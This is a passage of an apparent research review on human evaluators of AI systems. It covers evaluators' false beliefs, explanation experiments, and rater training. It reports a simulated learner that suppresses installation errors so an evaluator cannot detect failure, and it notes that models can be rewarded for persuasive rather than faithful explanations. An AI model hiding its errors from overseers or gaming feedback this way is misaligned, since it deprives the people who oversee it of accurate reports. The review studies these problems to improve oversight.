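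These people could have run a test that exposed the refund error, but they had to think of it first. Sena and Howard's robot teachers had a similar problem when they chose their own tests. In the refund case, knowing how refunds are supposed to work would probably have helped more than knowing how the agent was trained. Tests written by someone else can also give false confidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers sometimes treat test results as guarantees that an agent's code is correct, although a test covers only what its writer thought of.

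A record of every step does not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With the ordinary display of steps and summaries, people missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy was not meaningfully better. This added confidence could mislead developers who give confident evaluators more weight.

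The form of the evidence may matter as much as the amount. In *EVIDENT* (2026), AI judges assessed agents that work through graphical interfaces. The judges agreed with human labels 58% to 72% of the time when they received raw screenshots, and 89% to 97% when software had first extracted the relevant evidence from the same runs. Human evaluators may well have similar trouble with a long series of screenshots. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts judged 100 runs using the completion criteria and a list of discrepancies in the database after each run, which at least showed them the consequences of the AI's actions.

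#### Judgements that access doesn't settle

People still disagree sometimes when they can see what happened. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), people run two programs before voting for the better one. Two experienced programmers re-judged 470 of these comparisons and agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, so the original voters did about as well as another expert would have. But everyone ran the code, so we can't tell from these figures how much running it helped.

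*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that near-ties were more common in BigCodeArena (41%) than in Chatbot Arena (17.6%), a similar site for comparing chatbots. The tasks differ, so this doesn't mean that running code makes people less decisive. Running a program can show whether it works, but people also care about how readable its code is and how pleasant the program is to use.

Whether an agent followed the rules can be harder to judge than whether it got the right result. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and agreed least on whether the agent had complied with policy. Four automatic evaluators matched the final human labels on this question 59.5% to 67.2% of the time, while answering "compliant" every time would have matched the labels 68.8% of the time. If the human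 labels are unreliable, these low scores may partly reflect unclear rules.

A direct test would have people judge the same agent runs with and without access to the environment, and with and without a lesson on it. No one seems to have run that experiment yet. The shopping study comes closest, because the same people rated the same conversation before and after learning the outcome, but the outcome was a single fact that they didn't have to look for.

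### Modelling the false belief

Instead of teaching evaluators, developers can correct for their false beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) did this for people's actions in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*. Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most methods would treat their clumsy flying as random error. Reddy and colleagues instead searched for a version of the game's physics in which the same flying would have made sense, and found that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

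The software then used the false belief to help them. For each key press, it calculated where the craft would have gone in the slower game and fired whichever thruster would take it there in the real one. People landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. They also felt they understood the physics better, although nobody had taught it to them.

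This works only if the developers know what people were trying to do. A pilot who dives into the ground may have underestimated gravity or may want to crash, and developers can't tell which from the key presses alone. Reddy and colleagues therefore learned people's beliefs on tasks with known goals. They needed several such tasks, because with only one landing site, any key press would fit the assumption that the pilot expected it to lead there. They also assumed that people's beliefs didn't change, and described those beliefs with at most seven numbers. In a simulation, they then used the learned beliefs to infer unknown goals from misguided actions. That is closer to what evaluators need, but ratings contain much less detail than a sequence of key presses.

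#### What ratings can and cannot recover

Lang and colleagues asked what developers could learn from ratings if they knew each evaluator's belief exactly. Suppose that $G$ is the true return and a learner is considering $G + G'$ instead. They proved that the two lead to the same choices, apart from a constant added to every total, exactly when

$$G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

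The set $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains the changes that average to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator sees. The set $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains the changes that could come from rewards attached to individual situations. If only $G' = 0$ is in both, enough feedback reveals the evaluator's true values despite the false belief. Otherwise, no amount of feedback of the same kind can determine those values.

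The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. A simulated learner that knew the evaluator's belief chose the quiet installation whether the evaluator was trusting or sceptical. A briefing that only adjusted the evaluator's trust could not have achieved that.

The ambiguity remains for CUDA because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have suppressed errors. A learner can therefore infer from the feedback only an average of the values of the two kinds of success. It could conclude that success with errors suppressed is very good and ordinary success is poor. When the installation had a 50% chance of success and the evaluator was 50% suspicious, the learner that knew the evaluator's belief still hid its errors. It chose correctly in the other CUDA case tested, but the researchers attribute this to luck.

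Developers will never know people's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues proved that, when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small mistake about those beliefs causes only a limited mistake about the values. A more basic difficulty is that nobody forms a probability for every possible history of a computer.

#### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace whole histories with features, such as whether code is valid or has a security hole. In their model, an evaluator scores the code by adding up the values of the features the evaluator believes it has.

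Suppose an evaluator gives 3 points for valid code and deducts 10 for a security hole. They miss the hole in a valid program and score it 3. If they miss every hole, their scores contain no information about how bad holes are, and a learner could even infer that holes are good. But suppose they notice the hole in a second valid program and score it −7. A learner with information about what the evaluator noticed in each program can compare the two scores, infer that a hole takes off 10 points, and lower the first program's score to −7, even though the evaluator still thinks that program is fine.

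The evaluator therefore doesn't have to notice every hole, but must notice some. If they never recognise a feature, there is nothing to correct. The developers must know which holes existed and which the evaluator noticed. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model to represent what is in the code, and the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator to represent what people believe. They call the prompting idea speculative, because a model that imitates a person's answers may not represent the code internally as that person would. Their paper is theoretical, and they test none of this.

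#### Does this make teaching unnecessary?

If modelling people's misunderstandings worked outside small examples, people would not need to understand the environment to give useful feedback. But it may be harder than explaining the environment to them. Developers who can identify exactly which error messages people overlook could often just show them those messages.

Modelling evaluators' beliefs is most useful when they can't realistically learn the environment or see the outcome, and when their mistakes are consistent. A false belief that everyone shares is the worst kind for a majority vote, but it may be the easiest to model because one correction fits everyone. If developers brief evaluators halfway through a project and keep the old correction, they will be adjusting for a mistake that people have stopped making. They would need to record whether each judgement came before or after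 the briefing.

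## Explaining how a system reaches its outputs

Developers can try to correct people's false beliefs about a system by explaining how it works, instead of modelling those beliefs. If the explanation is short enough, this could take less effort than any other remedy. The best-known experiment on this approach taught people about a music recommender. Later writers often overstate its results when they cite it as evidence that understanding a system leads to better feedback.

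### A radio station and a 15-minute lesson

For *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) built an internet radio service called AuPair and had 62 people, only one of whom knew any computer science, use it over five days. Listeners started a station by naming an artist, then corrected its song choices. They could rate a song out of five, say it was too mellow, tell the station to prefer or avoid music that matched certain words, or rule out a whole decade.

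Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on AuPair's controls. Thirty of them, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how the program worked. They learned how it decided which artists were similar, which acoustic features it extracted from a recording, and where it got its descriptive words, with sources including music charts and Facebook pages. This could plausibly help someone give better feedback. A listener who knows how the program uses words has a reason to ask for "Merseybeat" instead of "oldies", because a specific word steers it better.

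To measure people's mental models, Kulesza and colleagues described six goals, such as getting more music like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve each one. Scores ranged from −24 for someone who was confidently wrong every time to +24 for someone who was confidently right every time. The group that received the extra lesson scored significantly higher immediately afterward (p = .004) and again five days later (p < .001). This group didn't find the system more mentally demanding than the others did.

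Using AuPair for five days did not significantly improve either group's score, but the people without the extra lesson became more confident that they understood it. Their average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, and by the end there was no sign of a difference from the taught group's 5.3. Practice can correct some false beliefs, as it did for the players in Sophie's Kitchen, but here it seems mainly to have made people comfortable with the beliefs they had.

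#### Did the lesson improve the stations?

Musical taste has no right answers, so the researchers asked people how satisfied they were with the playlists and whether adjusting the station had been worth the effort. They also recorded the number of interactions and the time people spent.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction, taught against untaught | No significant difference (p = .129) |
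| Satisfaction and soundness of the mental model | No significant relation (p = .272) |
| Satisfaction and improvement in the model over five days | Just short of significance (p = .053, R² = .06) |
| Worth of the effort and improvement in the model | Positive (p = .041, R² = .07) |
| Number of interactions and improvement, taught group | Positive (p = .031, r = .39) |
| Number of interactions and improvement, untaught group | None (p = .952, r = .01) |
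| Time spent and improvement in the model | Negative (p = .032, r = −.27) |

Only the first row compares the randomly assigned groups and so directly tests the lesson. It shows no significant benefit. Kulesza and colleagues don't give the two groups' averages, but if they subtracted the groups in the same order as in their other tests, the untaught people were slightly more satisfied.

The significant results all concern how much a person's mental model improved. But people took the first quiz after the lesson, so "improvement" covers only what they learned in the following five days, not what the lesson had taught them. Improvement also accounts for only 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort (R² = .07). Perhaps people who enjoyed tinkering with their stations both learned more and felt better about the time they had put in.

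Kulesza and colleagues considered whether the interactions might have caused the learning rather than the reverse. They thought this unlikely because interactions correlated with improvement only in the taught group. But with about 30 people in each group, the two groups' correlations don't differ significantly (p ≈ .13 by a standard test).

Finally, the study did not measure the quality of the feedback. The count of interactions included skipping to the next song and looking up a song's features, so a high count may mean careful correction or a station full of songs the listener disliked. Kulesza and colleagues wrote in their abstract that explanations "may elicit more and better feedback", which is fair as a hypothesis. Three years later, some of the same researchers wrote that the study had found a linear correlation between the quality of a person's mental model and their ability to control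 the system. But the original paper reports that the soundness of a person's mental model had little effect on the measures of success, though the change in soundness mattered slightly.

The lesson corrected people's beliefs with few resources, and the effect lasted at least five days. This is good evidence for half of premise 4. Testing the other half, that correcting beliefs improves feedback, requires a task with right answers.

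### True explanations and complete ones

While AuPair's listeners had a human teacher, the 17 participants in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) got printed explanations of why another recommender had picked each of up to eight songs. The researchers call an explanation *sound* if everything in it is true of the system, and *complete* if it covers the whole system.

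This recommender chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest sheets showed a few of the real trees, while the least sound replaced the whole vote with a single test on one feature. The most complete set of sheets added a diagram of the whole process, the recommender's confidence in each song, and a longer list of the listeners whose tastes it used.

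People who got explanations that were both sound and complete had three of the four highest scores for understanding, the best being 8.4 out of 10. Sound explanations that left a lot out produced some of the lowest scores. People with the real trees often concentrated on that one difficult sheet, and expressed uncertainty about twice as often as the others. One reader of the single-test version couldn't see why it kept going back to loudness, and the three people who trusted their explanations least had all received that version.

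These are only hints, because each group had just four or five people. But every participant at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a full list of its inputs. One person read that list several times and still asked whether the program knew the lyrics. Chatbot evaluators may just as easily forget a list in their guidelines of what a model cannot open or read.

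The study also gives no reason to think that the people who understood the system best would have made the best corrections. If anything, they were slightly less satisfied with their songs.

### Letting people edit the explanation

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) used a task with right answers. In explanatory debugging, the system shows the reasons for a prediction and the user corrects those reasons directly. A user who sees that a filter filed an email under "hockey" because of an irrelevant word can remove the word instead of relabelling emails until the filter stops using it.

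Their program sorted messages about hockey and baseball with naive Bayes, a method simple enough to explain truthfully on one screen. Each word in a message shifts the odds towards one topic:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{hockey} \mid d)}{\Pr(\text{baseball} \mid d)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{hockey})}{\Pr(\text{baseball})} \prod_n \left[\frac{\Pr(w_n \mid \text{hockey})}{\Pr(w_n \mid \text{baseball})}\right]^{f_n}$$

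Here $d$ is the message, $w_n$ is a word and $f_n$ is how often it appears. The first fraction on the right depends only on how many messages each folder already holds.

Suppose "Stanley" is six times as common in hockey messages, "tiger" is three times as common in baseball messages, and the two folders are equally full. If a message contains each word once, the odds are 6/3, or two to one, in favour of hockey. If the hockey folder held twice as many messages as the baseball folder, the odds would be four to one. The program showed each word's influence by its size, and drew a bar for each folder. Users could also drag a word's bar up or down. If the folders were equally full and someone made "tiger" count twelve to one for baseball, the prediction for the same message would switch to baseball, at odds of two to one.

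Seventy-seven people had 30 minutes to make the program's predictions as accurate as possible. The program began with ten labelled messages and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people saw the explanations and could add, remove or adjust words as well as label messages. The other 37 did not see the explanations and could only label messages.

| | Explanations and word controls | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
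| Messages labelled, on average | 47 | 182 |
| Mental model score (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 score at the end | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score if the program uses every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |

In the study in the third row, people who understood the program better had better classifiers and gained about twice as much per action. The radio study lacked this kind of evidence. But better understanding may not explain the difference, because these people also had controls that the labels-only group lacked. The labels-only group might have done just as well if they had been able to add words without seeing any explanation.

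The comparison of mental model scores isn't quite fair either. In the test, people predicted how a program would sort short messages and explained why. The explanation group had a sheet in front of them showing which words were important to the program's sorting, and the other group didn't. Even with this help, the explanation group averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size.

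Kulesza and colleagues report a correlation of .28 between mental model scores and F1 scores across all 77 people. One group scored higher on both, so this correlation could appear even if people who understood more did no better than others in their own group.

The last row of the table shows the effect of changing the learner. During the session, the program used ten words unless someone edited the list. The researchers later retrained each person's classifier on every word in the messages that person had labelled, and the labels-only group's average rose from 0.77 to 0.94, overtaking the group with explanations. The original program had not used most of the information in the labels-only group's labels. For the same number of actions, the explanation group still did at least as well, so explanations and word controls may be worthwhile when labels are scarce.

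### The same task with the two parts separated

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) independently varied whether people saw explanations and what feedback they could give. In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed 20 emails that a program had sorted by topic. Half saw the three words that most influenced each prediction. Within each half, some people could give no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the topic, and some named three words the program should use. The program was about 76% accurate in the first experiment and 94% in the second.

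The researchers then applied everyone's feedback to the program. In the first experiment, corrected labels raised its accuracy to 83.6% and suggested words raised it to 86.2%. Showing people explanations changed these results by less than 0.2%. The second program had less room to improve, and explanations again made almost no difference.

This study is the cleanest test of whether explanations improve feedback, because it measures the retrained program and gives both groups the same controls. It suggests that the advantage in the 2015 study came mostly from the word controls. But the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit. When the researchers asked for the correct topics, people got only 1% of them wrong and were unsure about another 7% or 8%, so explanations had little room to improve the labels. The explanations also showed only three words, much less than the screen in the 2015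 study showed.

Seeing the program's words affected which words people suggested. With the weaker program, 28% of people's words matched the program's if they had seen its words and 21% if they hadn't. With the better program, the shares were 52% and 40%. Copying does little harm when the program's words are good, but it means that some of the feedback just repeats the program's output.

Explanations of the weaker program made people more frustrated and less willing to trust or use it, while the chance to give feedback had the opposite effect. Four in five people who saw the explanations thought the program wasn't good enough, compared with about a quarter of those who didn't. So the explanations helped people see the program's faults but didn't lead to better corrections.

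In the first experiment, 60 people had no way to give feedback, yet 53% of them wrongly expected the program to correct an earlier mistake when it saw the same email again. Several described it as learning from its errors. One participant in the second experiment mentioned the machine gaining consciousness. This supports premise 2 but not premise 3, because the 60 people gave no feedback that their false belief could have distorted.

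### Explanations beside a harder question

The hockey emails may have been too easy, so it would help to test a task where people often get the label wrong. *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) asked people to judge from a census profile whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. Even one of the researchers, who knew the data well, got only 75% right.

The program selected the cases it was least certain about for labelling and retrained after each label. A third of the participants saw only the profile. Another third also saw the program's prediction, and the rest saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that had influenced it most, such as occupation and marital status. Everyone labelled 20 cases for a program that had barely started learning and 20 for one that had nearly finished.

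Feedback from people who saw only the profile raised the beginner program's accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for those who also saw the prediction and 11.8 for those who saw the explanation. These gains didn't differ significantly, and the nearly finished program hardly changed in any group. With only 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

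Adding the explanation to the prediction made people who had done well in the practice round label more accurately and people who had done badly label less accurately, a difference the averages did not show. The weaker labellers were more likely to agree with the program when it was wrong. The researchers call this *anchoring*, people's tendency to stick close to a figure or answer they have already seen.

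Anchoring is a particular problem here because the program selects only cases where its own prediction is close to a guess for evaluators to label. If the evaluator adopts that prediction, the program receives its own near-guess back as a human label. Workload also rose in the explanation group, but only among people with some experience of AI. They may have been the ones who examined the bar charts closely.

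More encouragingly, people who saw explanations rated them higher when the prediction was correct than when it was incorrect. They also tended to rate explanations higher when they wrongly rejected a prediction than when they rightly rejected one, although with 12 people this was only suggestive (p = .10). A learner might be able to use these ratings as a second signal alongside the label, but the one in this experiment did not, so it received only part of what people had understood.

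### Finding out that a model is right for the wrong reason

Explanations should be most useful when the output looks correct and only the reasoning is faulty. Suppose a model recognises a breed of dog by the snow behind it, because every photograph of that breed in its training data was taken in snow. It gives the correct answer on similar photographs, so an evaluator who sees only the answers has no reason to suspect a fault.

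In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, more than 80% of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. For each classifier, they saw photographs, its predictions and heat maps of the parts of each photograph that had supposedly influenced the prediction. They then rated how ready the classifier was to sell on a scale from 1 to 5. One classifier was sound, one relied on backgrounds, and the others had faults that made them predict visibly wrong breeds.

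People firmly rejected the classifiers that named the wrong breeds, but they cited the names as their reason and rarely mentioned the heat maps. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, most people noticed that the map didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected, but many did not treat this as decisive. That classifier's median rating was still 2 or 3, depending on the type of map, and some people recommended selling it.

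#### A warning and the right tool

These testers didn't know what kind of fault to look for. In the follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave 200 people a similar task and told half of them that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. About half of the 200 had trained a machine-learning model before.

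People saw either no explanation or one of three kinds. A heat map marks the parts of the picture that influenced the prediction. Concept scores show how much a prediction depends on a predefined concept, such as stripes. The third kind shows the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median willingness to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
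|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. People who received the warning but no explanation still gave it a 4. Only the warning combined with concept scores led people to reject the model.

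This is one of the few experiments to vary both a briefing and an assistance tool, and it shows how each can depend on the other. The warning gave people a reason to examine the concept scores. But someone has to define the suspicious concept before the tool can score it, so this combination works only for a fault that the developers already suspect.

The same paper explains why an unknown fault is so hard to find. In one test, a model learned to estimate bone age from X-rays partly by using a hospital tag that the researchers had added to the images of younger children. On X-rays without the tag, its heat maps gave no clear sign of a problem. To expose the fault, an evaluator would have to try an image with the tag, which requires already suspecting the tag. And when the researchers showed tagged images to a model that didn't rely on the tag, the heat maps often highlighted the tag anyway,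 so an evaluator who trusted them would have reported a fault that didn't exist.

### From understanding to better feedback

Researchers often test an explanation by asking people to predict what the system will do, or by asking whether they trust it and find it helpful. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, checked whether these results carry over to real decisions.

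The task was to judge whether the fat content of a plate of food was above some percentage, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar plates for which the AI had the fat content, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from the explanation. In another, people judged the food themselves and could use the AI's advice as they liked.

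People who predicted the AI's answers preferred and trusted the explanation that showed similar plates. People who made the decisions preferred and trusted the one that listed ingredients, but they noticed the AI's errors better when they saw similar plates. A developer who asked these decision-makers which explanation they liked would therefore have chosen the one that helped them notice fewer errors.

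Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task changes people's behavior by forcing them to study the explanation, since they can't answer without it. When people make their own decisions, they may only glance at the explanation or skip it, because thinking takes effort. The study's clearest reversal concerns what people liked and trusted, so it doesn't prove that quiz scores are useless. But the quizzes in the Kulesza studies resemble the prediction task quite closely, and asking participants whether the effort was worth it measures how they felt.

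An evaluator may learn that a chatbot can produce a citation without looking anything up, and pass a quiz on this, but the quiz doesn't test whether the knowledge will make their feedback more useful. Their ratings improve only if they remember it while reading a fluent answer, have time to check the citation, and find false citations often enough to change their choices. If both replies contain invented citations, the evaluator's knowledge may not change the comparison. And if evaluators can only click a button for the better reply, their feedback doesn't identify the citation as the problem.

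A convincing experiment would give taught and untaught people the same controls and a hard task with known answers. Smith-Renner and colleagues come closest, but their task was too easy. The census experiment had a hard enough task but was very small. Neither experiment showed that explanations improved the trained system.

### Can anyone explain a language model briefly and truthfully?

These experiments all used systems far simpler than a modern chatbot. The 2015 program could show all its reasons because it weighed only a few words and two folders. Even the music recommender's 100 decision trees were too many to fit on a sheet of paper, so people saw a sample. A large language model has billions of parameters, and no small group of them corresponds to the reason for a sentence the way a word's weight does for a prediction in naive Bayes.

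Kulesza and colleagues describe the trade-off for simpler models. An explanation that treats a neural network as a decision tree is understandable but less sound, because it describes a different model. One that lists only the ten most important of 10,000 features is less complete. For a language model, any explanation that an evaluator could read in a minute has to give up a great deal of soundness or completeness.

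Automatic methods don't remove the difficulty. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* also examined how heat maps change when a trained network's parameters are replaced with random ones, starting from the layers nearest the output. Several popular methods kept producing nearly the same map. A map that barely changes when much of the network has random parameters can't accurately describe what the network learned. Those were image models, but the example shows that a plausible explanation can have little connection to the system it is supposed to describe.

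A chatbot can also write an explanation of its own answer. The explanation is short and easy to read, but it is generated by the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer. Evaluators who prefer replies with convincing explanations may train the model to write persuasively, whether or not its explanations are accurate.

Evaluators may not need a complete explanation, however. A short statement about a language model can be true if it covers little, such as "It could not open the link." A log of the searches an agent ran can also be accurate, provided that ordinary software recorded it and the agent didn't write it from memory. Such statements don't explain why the model chose its words, but they can change a rating, and evaluators can apply them without a theory of neural networks. AuPair's extra lesson was somewhat similar, in that it covered a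 few facts about where words came from and how the program used them, and left out most of the mathematics.

How faithful an explanation has to be also depends on what the evaluator is judging. If a chatbot gives a proof with its answer, the evaluator can check each step, and a valid proof establishes the result however the model found it. Faithfulness matters when the evaluator is judging how the model will behave elsewhere. For example, a doctor might look at an X-ray and agree with all of a model's written reasons for its bone-age estimate, when the model had actually used the hospital tag on the image. The estimate would be right this time, but the doctor's approval would reward a method that fails at other hospitals.

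Most recent experiments that measured people's feedback did not explain how the model works internally. Dandekar and colleagues' driving videos, for example, showed people only what a car did. The 2026 display that stated a computer-using agent's assumptions comes closer to an explanation, but it did not make people's final judgements meaningfully more accurate.

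## Training evaluators to recognise a model's errors

Evaluators who can't follow how a model reached its answer may still be able to learn what its mistakes look like. Psychologists have long tested similar training on people who rate employees. In many of these experiments, actors following a script played the employees, and experts had already agreed on the rating each performance deserved, so the researchers could check whether training made people more accurate. This is rarely possible with chatbot ratings.

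### Warning people about common rating errors

Two well-known rating errors are *halo*, giving someone similar scores on everything because of a general impression, and *leniency*, scoring everyone too generously. Rater error training describes such errors and tells people to avoid them. People who take it make fewer of these errors, and researchers long assumed that their ratings also became more accurate. *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990) reports that only three published studies before 1981 had tested this assumption.

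None of the three studies found an improvement in accuracy. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), Borman used a training programme that had reduced rating errors in earlier research, but accuracy stayed the same. In a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence, people who took the training rated less accurately than people who had none.

Suppose a waiter is friendly and quick, and deserves 6 out of 7 for each. A manager who has just learned about halo may worry that two equal scores look suspicious, and lower one of them to 4. The ratings now show less halo, but one of them is wrong. Teaching managers to avoid leniency can be just as misleading, because companies hire selectively and poor performers tend to leave, so most of the remaining staff may deserve good scores. Bernardin and Pence concluded that the training teaches people what a set of ratings should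 look like instead of how to judge the work.

In *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, Pulakos (1983) randomly assigned 108 people to error training, accuracy training, both or neither. The accuracy training familiarised people with the rating scale and drew their attention to the behaviour they would have to judge. It made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but didn't improve accuracy. People who took both courses were less accurate than those who took only the accuracy training, so the warnings about errors seem to have undone some of its benefit.

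A later experiment suggests the opposite. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, tested several courses on 85 students and 42 employees. The group whose course combined error training with all the other training rated an employee's main tasks closest to the experts' ratings. But that course also covered the most material, and only 15 students took it. People who took error training alone knew more about rating biases when quizzed, but their ratings weren't the closest to the experts'. As with explanations of AI systems, people can learn what they are taught without giving better ratings.

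Error training may improve written feedback. *Rater Training in Medical Education*, a review, describes a study in which eight surgeons judged a video of someone tying a knot. Agreement was no better among those who had watched a video on rating errors (0.71, against 0.80 for the others), but they wrote more specific comments. A study of eight people is only weak evidence.

Guidelines for chatbot evaluators could easily make them overcorrect. If evaluators learn that people tend to overrate long replies, they may start marking long replies down, including those that are long because the question was complicated.

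### A shared standard and practice with answers

In 1981, Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative called frame-of-reference training. Trainees discuss what the job requires, then read descriptions of an outstanding, an average and an unsatisfactory worker. They rate each one and justify their ratings. The trainer then reveals the correct ratings, explains them, and discusses any differences from the trainees' ratings. Trainees learn what kind of performance earns a 3 or a 6, so they don't have to guess the direction of their own bias.

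This training works fairly well. Reviews that pool many studies usually express its effect as $d$, the difference between the trained and untrained groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report that Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) found an effect on accuracy of $d = 0.83$, and that Roch, Woehr and colleagues (*Rater training revisited*, 2012) found $d = 0.50$. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained person is more accurate than about 80% of untrained people if $d = 0.83$, and about 69% if $d = 0.50$. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because Roch and colleagues pooled over four times as many studies. They also found that the benefit depends on how researchers measure accuracy.

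#### What makes it work

Bernardin and Pence tried a similar approach in 1980. They gave one group a 45-minute lecture and discussion, in which people came up with examples of good, average and poor work, but no practice ratings or feedback. This group rated more accurately than the group given error training, but no more accurately than people with no training.

Later courses added practice and feedback and did better than no training. But in several studies of these courses, the comparison groups had no practice, and in some they also had less training time, so any kind of practice might have produced part of the benefit. *Rater training* (*International Journal of Selection and Assessment*) used a stricter control group to separate the effects of practice, feedback and lesson content. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on those ratings increased the gain.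 The lesson content made people agree more with each other, but it didn't make them more accurate than the control group.

If this holds for AI evaluators, a developer who measures only agreement could mistake a lecture for effective training.

#### Results outside the laboratory

Medical schools train the doctors who mark practical exams, in which a student might examine an actor playing a patient. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of such training, most of which used a frame-of-reference approach. Some studies found modest gains in accuracy or consistency, others found hardly any change, and in some the examiners simply became stricter. In a 1980 study, two and a half hours of training made no significant difference to how well examiners agreed when they marked the same videos again two months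 later. Where training helped, it seemed to help most with borderline performances.

Better training materials may not improve evaluators' ratings. A study in *Rater Training in Medical Education* assigned 44 surgeons to a short or a more immersive frame-of-reference course. Ratings matched the experts' 80% of the time after the short course and 88% after the immersive one, a difference that could be due to chance.

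Bernardin and Buckley intended the training mainly for people whose standards differ from everyone else's. Stamoulis tested whether such people gain more from it than others do. The training improved accuracy overall, but Stamoulis didn't find that these people gained more, so there is little basis yet for training only them.

Frame-of-reference training also depends on someone knowing the correct rating. Developers can supply the correct rating for arithmetic or for code with a thorough set of tests. For a question such as how warm a chatbot should be, the "correct" rating is the developers' preference, and the training teaches evaluators to share it.

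### Learning to spot machine-written text

One way to test whether people can learn a language model's habits is to ask them whether a person or a model wrote a text. The tester always knows the answer. But machine-written text can be correct, so recognising it is a different skill from recognising errors.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 people on Mechanical Turk to judge whether a person or one of OpenAI's early language models had written each of five stories, news articles or recipes. Guessing would score 50%. People were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with its more capable successor, GPT-3.

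The evaluators were about equally confident with both models. Their explanations often contradicted each other. For example, some took spelling mistakes as evidence of a human writer, while others took them as evidence of a machine. Many underestimated the models, and one wrote that AI usually has terrible grammar. These false beliefs about what the system could do are good evidence for premise 2. But the beliefs conflicted, so they didn't all produce the same error. The evaluators did share some error, since about two thirds of their guesses with GPT-3 were "human", although half of the passages were machine-written.

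#### Three short lessons

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new people one of three lessons before the GPT-3 task:

- *Instructions* told people that repetition and factual mistakes could be useful clues, while grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- *Examples* had people judge three practice passages. After each, they saw the correct answer and an explanation.
- *Comparison* used the same passages and explanations but paired each with a passage from the other source, and people had to pick the machine's.

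Accuracy rose to 55% at most. Only the lesson with examples improved accuracy significantly overall, and its effect wasn't significant for any single kind of text. The gains were 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples may have corrected the idea that machines can't write creatively.

The instructions are about as close as any experiment has come to briefing people on a language model's typical faults, and they had very little effect. They were also easy to skip, because the only task was to read them. The examples resemble frame-of-reference training, but three passages are very little practice, and the results can't show what effect thirty would have had.

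#### People who needed no lesson

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found far larger differences between people. They paid freelancers to read articles of up to 1,000 words, half by journalists and half by AI models, and gave them no training or feedback. Four of the freelancers didn't use language models, or used them only for things other than writing. In the first batch of articles, by GPT-4o, these four recognised 56.7% of the machine-written ones but also labelled about half of the human ones as AI. Five people who often used language models for writing or editing recognised 92.7% and mislabelled only 3% or 4% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles in the study, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

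The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word, while the experienced readers knew which words the models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The inexperienced readers also expected AI to make more grammatical mistakes than human writers, but it makes fewer. Their confidence was nearly as high as the experienced readers', at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

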